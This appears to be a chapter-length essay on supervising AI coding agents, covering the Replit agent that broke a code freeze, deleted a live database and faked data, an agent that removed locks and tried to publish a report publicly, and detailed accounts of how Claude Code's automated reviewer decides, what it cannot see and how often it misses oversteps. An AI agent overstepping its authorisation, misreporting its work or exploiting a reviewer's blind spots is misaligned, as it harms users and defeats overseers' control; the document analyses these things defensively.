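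The agent's later conduct was better evidence of whether it would follow rules than its apology. Lemkin went back to using Replit on 19 July and tried to impose another freeze the next day. He said the agent broke it seconds after he had posted that no one could enforce a freeze in such tools. An apology in a chat doesn't change the model, so unless the program saves a new instruction or the company changes something, the next session starts with an agent just as likely to break the rule.

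Masad called the deletion "Unacceptable" and announced changes on X. Replit was rolling out automatic separation of development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system, and working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it touch their code. These changes give users better reason to rely on the product than the apology did. An agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, however it interprets a freeze, and a working rollback limits the damage if the agent does reach it.

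An executive's announcement is only a claim until someone tests it. A user could do so by asking the agent, while it works on the development version, to read a record that exists only in the live database. She would learn more from a single refused connection than from weeks of good behaviour, because a block acts the same way each time until someone changes the settings or the software. But that result covers only one route, and separating the databases would not prevent the fake data and reports that Lemkin had complained of before the deletion.

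Users often respond to a failure by changing what they tell the agent. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants what they would do differently in the longer term, changes to instructions made up 36% of their proposals, more than any other type. Participants proposed permission changes more often when the agent had overstepped its authority. But those who had experienced a failure were less likely to suggest permission changes than those who had only imagined one, and favoured new instructions and manual checks.

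Lemkin had already tried firm instructions. In a video about the agent's errors, which included a database of 4,000 fictional people, he said he had told it eleven times in capital letters not to do this. If the shop developer's agent connects to the live database despite her order, taking the password out of the project's settings file, and changing it in case the agent has kept a copy, would do more than repeating the order more forcefully.

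## Approving actions: people and automated reviewers

Taking the password out of the settings file would close one route to the live database. The agent could still do harm with the access it needs for its work, so its actions need review before they run. The developer can review them herself by answering permission prompts, or leave that to an automated reviewer. In tests published in 2026, people approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. Automated reviewers caught far more but still let some through.

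### Why people stop reading prompts

Habituation is the loss of attention to a prompt that is almost always harmless. Suppose one in 1,000 of the developer's permission prompts is dangerous, and she needs ten seconds to read each one properly. She would spend almost three hours reading for every dangerous command she caught. Because careful reading takes time and rarely helps, she can slip into approving by reflex without deciding to.

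Phones and web browsers had this problem long before agents did. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list of permissions when installing an app. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million browser security warnings. Users continued past 70% of Google Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites. So people don't ignore every warning, and a warning's design can make a large difference.

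In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. These rates don't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because if one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user might approve 99.9% of them. The rise could also reflect a change in who still answers prompts, because some users had switched to the automated reviewer by August.

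As part of its evidence that users approve commands reflexively, Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, so they are evidently willing to refuse when a request gets their attention. But users would refuse commands less often than plans even if they read every one, because a command is usually a small step in work they have already asked for, whereas they can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

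A high rejection rate also doesn't show that people judge plans independently. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with a coding agent and recommend a policy. Unknown to the specialists, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour on each of four analytical decisions. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. When later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. A developer might likewise reject the plans she dislikes but accept the others for reasons the agent gave her.

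### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran a more direct test of attention and published it in August 2026, when it announced that the automated reviewer would become the default. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

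Testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the reviewer allowed.

By these figures, the testers and the reviewer together would have blocked 943 commands: 137 that both blocked, 800 that only the reviewer blocked, and 6 that only a tester blocked. The 137 is the 143 commands that testers blocked minus the 6 that got past the reviewer.

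| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated reviewer would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%, and 110 would still have run. If testers had caught the 116 commands the reviewer missed at the same rate as the rest, they would have stopped about 17 of them, not 6. The commands that got past the reviewer seem to have looked harmless to people too, and a human check adds little to an automated one if both tend to miss the same things.

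Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. The developer could easily answer 50 prompts during the hour her agent needs for the sales report. Either habituation or tiredness could explain the decline. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the position of the dangerous prompt was random. If it wasn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who worked fastest and read least.

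Habituation within the session can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even near the start. They may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work, or failed to recognise the danger. They may also not have cared, since the projects weren't theirs and approving a command couldn't harm them. A developer protecting her own shop has more to lose and knows which commands are unusual for her project, so she would probably catch more than 13.6%. Nobody knows how many more, but she would need to catch almost nine in ten to match the reviewer.

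The test may also have been unusually easy for the reviewer. Anthropic's test commands were clearly dangerous and replaced the text of unrelated prompts, whereas the real oversteps in its log looked like reasonable steps towards something the user had asked for. Anthropic also benefits when customers let the agent run longer. The experiment is good evidence that people miss most dangerous commands when they have no stake in the project, but much weaker evidence about how a careful owner compares with the reviewer.

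### Code review over seven months

Developers also approve finished changes, which they see less often than permission prompts and can examine at their own pace. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies whether these reviews also become less careful, using 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents in public software projects during 2025.

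Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6% of reviews. When the researchers split each person's record into an early and a late half, approval rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Individually, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest did not change.

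They then checked several explanations other than a change in the reviewers' attitude to agents:

- Approval might have risen for everyone as the year went on. When they estimated the effects of experience and of the date separately, experience accounted for nearly all of the increase. The two are hard to separate, though, because a person's later reviews are also her more experienced ones.
- Agents might have submitted smaller changes. The median size stayed flat.
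- Reviewers might have become more lenient about all code. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' changes rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July.
- One agent might have improved. Among people who reviewed the work of several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Devin and Codex, at 8.7 to 9.8 points. It fell for Cursor, but that estimate rests on only ten cases.

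Three explanations remain. Reviewers may have learned that agents' code deserves more trust, they may have had too much work and let more through, or they may have become habituated. Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload, mainly because the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate stayed steady wrote about as many as before. The median time between an agent submitting a change and the review arriving also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests a backlog.

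The drop in comments is ambiguous, because people mostly comment on problems they find. If the agents' code had improved, attentive reviewers would also have approved more and commented less. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, since all four main agents received updates during the study and they had no measure of code quality, but their title is more definite than this evidence allows. Even in the last tenth of their reviews, these reviewers approved less than half the time, far below the 97% approval rate for permission prompts.

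### How an automated reviewer decides

Claude Code's automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls auto mode, is unusually well documented. Suppose the developer switches it on, and the agent asks to run a command while it looks for the slow step in the sales report. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and the company's March account of the design, the program handles the request in this order:

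1. It compares the action with any permission rules the developer has written. A matching rule usually settles the matter at once, though auto mode sets aside rules so broad that they would let almost any command skip review.
2. If no rule applies, it lets the agent read files and edit most files inside the project folder without review.
3. It sends everything else to the reviewer, which makes a quick pass and gives a bare yes or no. The instructions for this pass tell the model to block when in doubt.
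4. If the quick pass comes out in favour of blocking, the model goes through the same material again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.
5. If the model still decides to block, the agent gets a refusal, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to get round the block.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. Once she approves an action, automatic review resumes.

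When nobody is available to ask about a blocked action, the agent skips it and keeps working. When the agent hands part of its task to a second agent, the reviewer checks the assignment, each action the second agent takes and, at the end, its full record.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's actions apart from simple lookups, and the project's file of standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't get approval by claiming that the user has already agreed. It also doesn't receive command output or the contents of files the agent reads, where an attacker could hide instructions. A separate check scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

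The reviewer did worse at catching real oversteps when Anthropic showed it both the explanations and the output. A version that saw only the agent's actions missed the fewest oversteps, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The current reviewer still can't check facts that appeared only in a command's output. For example, if the agent asks to delete a folder whose name came from an earlier command, the reviewer can't tell which folder that is, so it blocks the deletion until the agent writes out the full location or the user names the folder.

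The reviewer mainly checks whether the user authorised this particular action. Anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, even if it would serve the user's goal. A request to tidy up some branches therefore doesn't authorise a mass deletion, and asking whether something can be fixed doesn't authorise fixing it. The default rules also block many kinds of action, such as releasing software to live systems, switching off security checks or changing a live database's structure, unless the user has clearly asked for them.

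The reviewer gives some weight to the shop developer's order never to touch the database. It treats a limit that the user states in conversation as a reason to block an action, even if its default rules would allow it, and the agent can't lift the limit by deciding that some condition has been met. This helps her because one of the default rules lets an agent read a project's password file and send each password to the service it belongs to.

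However, the reviewer finds her order by rereading the conversation before each decision. When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code condenses it, and the order can be lost. She can repeat the order in the standing instructions, which the reviewer also reads. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which blocks matching actions in every mode. But a deny rule works on the text of a command, so it may not catch a test script that opens its own connection. Removing the password would also cover that case.

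The reviewer doesn't judge whether the agent's work is correct. For example, an edit that drops refunded orders from the sales report goes ahead without review because it is an ordinary change inside the project folder.

### What the reviewer gets wrong

An automated reviewer can block harmless actions or allow dangerous ones, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. In March 2026 Anthropic published both error rates. It measured needless blocks on 10,000 actions from its employees' real sessions, and misses on 52 real oversteps and, separately, on 1,000 invented attempts to send data out.

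| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower pass makes the reviewer bearable to use by cutting needless blocks from 850 to 40 in every 10,000 actions, but the reviewer then misses more than twice as many real oversteps. Using only the quick pass would be safer if people put up with the interruptions, but they would probably turn the reviewer off if it needlessly blocked about one action in twelve.

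Even at the 0.4% rate, an agent has about a 55% chance of at least one needless block over 200 reviewed actions, assuming that each action carries the same independent risk. A needless block usually does little harm because the agent tries another way. Anthropic reports that Gusto, one of the companies that use auto mode, sees at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, but that figure doesn't separate needless blocks from warranted ones.

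The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate based on about nine misses among 52 oversteps, so the true rate for such oversteps could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also excludes oversteps that nobody noticed, because all 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, the user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed change to the code, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history on the shared server. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions to correct this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

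A miss rate that looks small for one action can be large for an agent that keeps trying. Suppose an agent makes three attempts to get round an obstacle, each an overstep with an independent 17% chance of getting past the reviewer. The chance that at least one succeeds is 43% (1 − 0.83^3), and the program doesn't ask the user until the third block in a row. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a reviewer that blocks one will often block a similar one. But in Lim and Neo's sessions, one agent did keep trying, removing a second lock after its first attempt on a file failed.

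Anthropic has strengthened the reviewer since March, partly through a two-week trial with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Apollo inserted invented attacks into records of real coding work and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that got through. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. When Apollo tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though the rate on unseen attacks alone may be somewhat higher because Anthropic had already studied the others. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate for ordinary use, because the attacks were designed to be hard to catch.

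The first independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a far worse result. It tested auto mode in April on 128 requests about running and maintaining software systems. Each request made the user's aim clear but left the exact target, the reach of the action or its risk unclear. The agents took 253 actions that changed something while working on these requests. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

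Part of the problem was that the reviewer never checks file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the actions. When the command they expected to use wasn't available, agents often edited files instead, with much the same result. Even among the 160 actions it did check, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues don't think their 81% contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they chose tasks where authorisation is hard to judge. The difference suggests that the reviewer's accuracy depends heavily on how precisely the user words the request. A request about the slow query in one named report gives the reviewer something definite to compare each action with, unlike a request for a general tidy-up. Anthropic has added many rules since April, so the percentages may be out of date.

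Later outside work doesn't yet settle how good the current version of auto mode is. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares auto mode with a new approval method, but it runs the reviewer on GPT-5.6 Luna instead of one of Anthropic's models, so it tests the rules and instructions more than the product people use.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 2,160 attempts succeeded. This is weak evidence for the reviewer, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against the latest Claude models with no safeguards. At that rate, only about two of the 2,160 attempts would have succeeded.

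The ten repetitions of a scenario also aren't independent tests. If each set of ten counts as one test, the 95% upper bound on the share of scenarios where an attack succeeds is about 4%, by the rule of three. In the same evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell for 19.03% of attacks when Codex gave it full access and 5.83% with Codex's automated review, so a reviewer can make more difference to a model that is easier to mislead. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results.

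*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack on auto mode reported by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who says it works 80% of the time. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, agrees with Rehberger that unattended agents still need a sandbox and limited network access, and should have no credentials within reach. Earlier the same month, Willison had accepted that automated review is better than asking people to approve one action after another, but he noted that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment and asked for more independent confirmation.

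### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic bases its most direct claim about real use on sessions recorded in May and June 2026. Its safety system had flagged these sessions for review, and they came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for how severe the harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 means something like deleting rows from a live database.

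Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm happens in either mode. Suppose the two modes are equally dangerous, with serious harm in 63 of every 10,000 sessions. If there are 10,000 sessions in each mode and the safety system flags all the harmful ones, but flags 1,000 manual sessions in total and 2,625 in auto mode, the harmful shares are 6.3% and 2.4%. This could happen if auto mode sessions run longer and give the system more occasions to flag something harmless. To rule out this possibility, Anthropic would have to publish the number of flagged sessions and total sessions in each mode.

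Users also chose their own mode. People may prefer to approve each action when working on a live system, and Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so manual sessions may include more work that could cause severe harm. But the comparison could also understate the reviewer's advantage, since people may use auto mode for longer and more ambitious tasks that offer more chances to do damage. The figures are consistent with Anthropic's claim that auto mode reduces harm, but they don't establish it on their own.

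Anthropic also gives examples of actions its reviewer has blocked inside the company. When an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another case, an agent tried to stop programs across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have cut off training jobs running on hundreds of specialised chips. These examples show that the reviewer can prevent serious harm, but they don't show how often it fails, because Anthropic selected them from its successes.

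Claude Code has moved towards automated review faster than independent evidence has accumulated. According to Anthropic, newer versions start interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan, not only those that switched in August, unless a setting overrides this. In its documentation, Anthropic still suggests manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

That advice fits what Anthropic has said about auto mode. In March the company wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action, because it replaces her judgement with that of a model that sometimes errs. In August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The shop developer can let the reviewer handle the routine commands for the sales report and write a rule that makes Claude Code ask her before it runs anything that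 releases the change.

### The case for supporting the human overseer

Anthropic's experiment seems to imply that people should mostly stop approving actions. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue instead that people oversee agents badly because the products wear down the attention and skill that oversight requires, and that developers and employers should change the products and the working conditions.

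Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing can't replace human judgement, because nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do. Users of these products have to do their own work while supervising a stream of plans, commands and results that arrives faster than they can follow. They fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. As the agent does more of the work, they also practise less and lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. Mitchell and colleagues take this last point from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that operators lose their skills but still have to take over in the hardest situations.

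Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often use people's approval as a signal when they train and evaluate models. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make it even easier to approve without thinking. This is a hypothesis about future training, and they don't show that it has happened.

They argue that people will not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a long sequence that is still under way. They also argue that better explanations would not solve the problem, because explanations can increase misplaced trust and do nothing for someone who is exhausted. They reject the idea that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, because it depends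 on advances that nobody has yet demonstrated.

Their remedies include better approval screens and changes in how people work. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate reviewers, have people regularly do their work without AI, and stop rewarding sheer output. They could also plant known errors in an agent's work to check whether reviewers still notice them. Anthropic's dangerous prompt was one such planted error, though the company used it to compare people with a model, not to help anyone improve.

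Much of the evidence for this argument comes from other settings, such as essay writing with a chatbot, or from developers' accounts of their own boredom. Mitchell and colleagues don't test whether their remedies make people better at supervising agents. Breaks might help, since testers in Anthropic's data did worse after 50 prompts. But rest alone would not be enough, because if a break only returned a tester to her early performance, she would still approve about 83% of dangerous commands.

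The disagreement with Anthropic is also narrower than it appears. Mitchell and colleagues support automated checks where human judgement isn't needed, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need it. An automated reviewer that spares a developer hundreds of harmless prompts helps with this. The concern is the prompt she gets after three blocks in a row. It asks her to approve an action the reviewer has flagged as dangerous, in the middle of work she hasn't been following, and approving it lets the agent continue. This is probably the prompt that most needs careful reading, and she may have had little recent practice at reviewing them.

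A company could test for this by planting a dangerous request among the few that still reach its staff. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse the results to judge performance, and that people might start aiming to score well on the test. The shop developer works alone, so she has nobody to plant the request for her.

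## How a safeguard changes what users hand over

A sandbox and an automated reviewer make the agent's actions less likely to do damage. They also give the shop developer a reason to assign more jobs and check fewer of the results. If her habits change enough, she can end up with more damage than she had without the safeguards.

### Expected harm with a working sandbox

The damage she should expect over some period is

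expected harm = N × p × (1 − c) × (1 − d) × L

N is the number of actions the agent takes, and p is the chance that an action is harmful. The sandbox contains a share c of the harmful actions, and the user catches a share d of the rest in time. L is the average loss from a harmful action that gets past both.

Suppose that without a sandbox the agent takes 100 actions a day and she catches half of the harmful ones. Her expected harm is 100 × p × 0.5 × L, or 50pL. She then switches on a sandbox that contains 80% of harmful actions. What happens next depends on how she responds:

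| Situation | N | d | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | 100 | 0.5 | 50pL |
| Sandbox, same habits | 100 | 0.5 | 10pL |
| Sandbox, four times the work | 400 | 0.5 | 40pL |
| Sandbox, little checking | 100 | 0.1 | 18pL |
| Sandbox, four times the work and little checking | 400 | 0.1 | 72pL |

In the last row, harm is 44% higher than without a sandbox, even though the sandbox works as it should. Neither change in her habits would have caused this increase alone. When she catches only a tenth of the harmful actions, harm reaches the level it would have without a sandbox at about 278 actions a day.

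These numbers are invented, and a single value of c hides how much the sandbox's protection varies by kind of harm. A sandbox may stop nearly every attempt to delete files elsewhere on her laptop, but it does not stop faulty work. If she reviews the sales report less carefully because the sandbox is on, her expected harm from silent defects rises from 50pL to 90pL with the same 100 actions, and to 360pL with 400.

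The formula also assumes that she catches the same share of harmful actions whether or not a safeguard has already removed some. This may overestimate how many she catches when a safeguard is in place. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands that got past the automated reviewer than of other dangerous commands.

### When extra reliance is reasonable

The rise in expected harm from 50pL to 72pL can be worth accepting. The agent does four times as much work, and the expected harm per action falls from 0.5pL to 0.18pL. The user is better off if the extra 300 actions and the time she saves on checking are worth more to her than the added 22pL of expected harm.

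It can be reasonable for users to check an agent's actions less when it runs in a sandbox. Suppose a harmful action takes eight hours to repair, and a user who spends 17 minutes reading 100 actions catches half of the harmful ones. If one action in 100 is harmful, reading saves her an average of four hours of repairs without a sandbox and 48 minutes with one that contains 80% of harmful actions, so she should keep reading. If only one in 1,000 is harmful, reading saves 24 minutes of repairs without the sandbox and about five with it. With the sandbox, she would then spend more time reading than she saves, so she is right to stop.

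The extra reliance is unwarranted when she is wrong about what the sandbox protects against, for instance if she thinks it makes the report's figures more reliable. It is also hard to defend when someone else bears the loss. If the agent leaks customers' addresses, the customers suffer most of the harm, and she may leave much of it out of L.

People seem to make some of these distinctions. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally and An, 2026), 20 students did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. They gave it wide freedom on low-stakes tasks and when they only wanted advice, but demanded confirmation before irreversible actions that other people would see. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described deliberately paying less attention when a task didn't deserve more. Another said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." That is harder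 to justify when a good record can hide silent defects.

### Risk compensation on the road

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk when one feels protected. The best-known case is the 1966 safety rules that required seat belts and other devices in all new American cars. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) that drivers had taken more risks since the rules came in. In an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls finding more accidents but less harmful ones, with no net change in driver deaths. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, instead attributes to him the claim that additional deaths among people outside the cars cancelled the benefit to those inside. In that case, as with the leaked addresses, the people harmed would not be the ones with the safeguard.

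This behavior can be reasonable. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, explain that an airbag makes speeding and following too closely less risky for the driver, because a crash is less likely to injure her. She can keep all of the added safety, trade it all for faster trips, or split it between the two. She may even choose to be less safe than before. Theory doesn't settle which she will choose, so researchers have to measure it.

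Winston and colleagues followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, about 270 of whom switched to a car with an airbag and about 270 to one with antilock brakes. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Winston and colleagues concluded that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips. But they had no data on how fast people drove, and only 32 accidents in their original sample involved even a possible injury, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

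Other researchers have mostly found a smaller offset, or none:

- Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the protection from the devices far outweighed it.
- Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset.
- Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that seat belts reduced deaths, though by less than the official estimate, and found no significant support for risk compensation.
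- Anderson, Liang and Sabia, in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended that work to 2019. The stricter kind of seat belt law went with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles.

Peltzman now calls his seat belt research "a primitive piece of work", and says his critics accept the basic theory but disagree about the size of the response.

Evidence from other protective equipment is also mixed. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told participants they were wearing an eye tracker, which was mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet group took more risks in laboratory tasks where a helmet gave no protection. But *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* (2023) found that adjusting real crash data for possible risk compensation barely changed the benefit of helmets. *People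 interact closer when a face mask is worn* reports that people stood nearer to someone in a mask, but that this offset at most part of the mask's protection.

Some psychologists go further and propose that people adjust their behavior to keep their perceived risk at a preferred level. This idea, called risk homeostasis, predicts that people who judge a safeguard's effect correctly will take enough extra risk to cancel nearly all of its benefit. Most of the evidence from road safety is against that.

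Hedlund's review, as summarised in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), concluded that risk compensation occurs in some settings and not in others, depending on how visible the safeguard is, how effective people think it is, how much they want to change their behaviour and how much control they have over the situation. All four conditions could favour compensation with coding agents. The developer switches the sandbox on herself and sees the prompts stop, its maker tells her that it works, she is short of time, and she alone decides how much to hand over. She can also easily give the agent four times as much work and stop checking it, whereas a driver with a new airbag is unlikely to drive four times as far or stop watching the road.

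### What users of agents do

No published experiment seems to have given some users of agents a sandbox, an undo function or a safety label, given others none, and measured how much work each group delegates and how much it checks. The available evidence is usage data, surveys, and experiments on other safeguards.

Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule by hand that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allow more than they appear to. A rule that allows any command starting with "python", for example, allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data over the network. Between about half and nearly all of the people with rules had one this broad, depending on how one reads Anthropic's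 figures. 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with checks bypassed.

These figures show users loosening a safeguard that interrupts them. That is different from taking more risk because a safeguard protects them, though some users may bypass the checks because they work in a sandbox. A less annoying safeguard can reduce risk-taking. Gusto, for example, adopted the automated reviewer because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards turning the checks off.

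Anthropic also reports that among its Team and Enterprise customers, users of the automated reviewer submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. If the number of actions grows at the same rate, the effect on harm depends mostly on how good the reviewer is. By Anthropic's figures, about 86 of 100 dangerous commands would run under manual approval, compared with about 14 of 125 under the reviewer. If instead 81% got through, as Ji and colleagues observed for unauthorised actions, about 101 of the 125 would run, slightly more than if the original 100 had all run unchecked.

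The 25% may also have little to do with the reviewer. Anthropic compared people who chose to use it with people who didn't, and busier or more enthusiastic developers may have adopted it first. Winston and colleagues had the same problem with cars, since safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy airbags. Even if Anthropic had assigned people at random, this figure wouldn't isolate the effect of a sandbox, because the reviewer replaces the user's approval and a sandbox does not.

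*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on sandboxes, from interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55.1% said so when safeguards limited risky actions. Three interviewees said they paid less attention in a controlled environment and relied on the sandbox. These are self-reports, and granting more requests inside a sandbox is often sensible, so the answers are good evidence that people respond to sandboxes but not that they respond too much.

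Another survey found no sign that developers who use more safeguards give agents more freedom, which risk compensation would predict. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how much freedom they gave agents in 11 kinds of work and which safeguards they used. The researchers tested 110 combinations of work and safeguard and found no significant link, though they had too few respondents to rule out a weak one.

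They did find that developers who gave agents more freedom approved actions without close review more often, in 48 of 77 combinations of work and action. In the formula, N is high and d is low for these developers, with no sign of a higher c to compensate, which is dangerous even if no sandbox caused it.

Their survey also fits poorly with a simple risk thermostat, in which people become more careful once they learn of a danger. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported knowing of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, but a single survey can't show whether the knowledge or the habit came first.

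*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closest to testing this. The experiment assigned 113 people without software backgrounds to one of three designs and had them supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another had an automated reviewer, and the third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

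The people who wrote their own rules blocked a smaller share of the excessive actions, 20.1 percentage points below the group that had to approve every action and 14.5 below the group with the reviewer. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and the participants themselves approved the other 133 when asked. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, so they had fewer to get tired of. Writing rules may have made them feel protected, so that they examined the remaining prompts less carefully, but Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways and can't isolate that effect.

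Safeguards can make people more careful, but they can also reassure them. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that warns chatbot users about risks. In a follow-up, 27 of 45 participants described more caution, more scrutiny or less trust towards chatbot answers when the tool was off. Yet 13 follow-up respondents also called the tool a reminder, a check, a source of reassurance or a safety net. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), a security experiment with agent systems, users tended to take warnings as a sign that the system was trustworthy. One IT professional who had not noticed the attack said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety." Unlike a warning, a sandbox that quietly blocks an action doesn't draw the user's attention to the danger, so the user has nothing to react to.

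### Safeguards and the agent's error rate

That silence can also mislead users about p. In one set of stress tests in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1, an older model from Meta, attempted a violation in 82% of cases, but the test environment blocked half of these attempts, so only 41% of cases ended in a violation. Someone who counted only completed violations would have thought the model half as likely to attempt one as it was.

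If a sandbox contains 80% of harmful actions, the shop developer would see only a fifth of the harm the agent attempts. Underestimating the harm does no damage while everything stays inside the sandbox. But if she exempts a tool such as Docker because the agent has caused so little trouble, harmful actions through that tool could be five times as frequent as she expects. She could correct her estimate by checking a log of blocked attempts.

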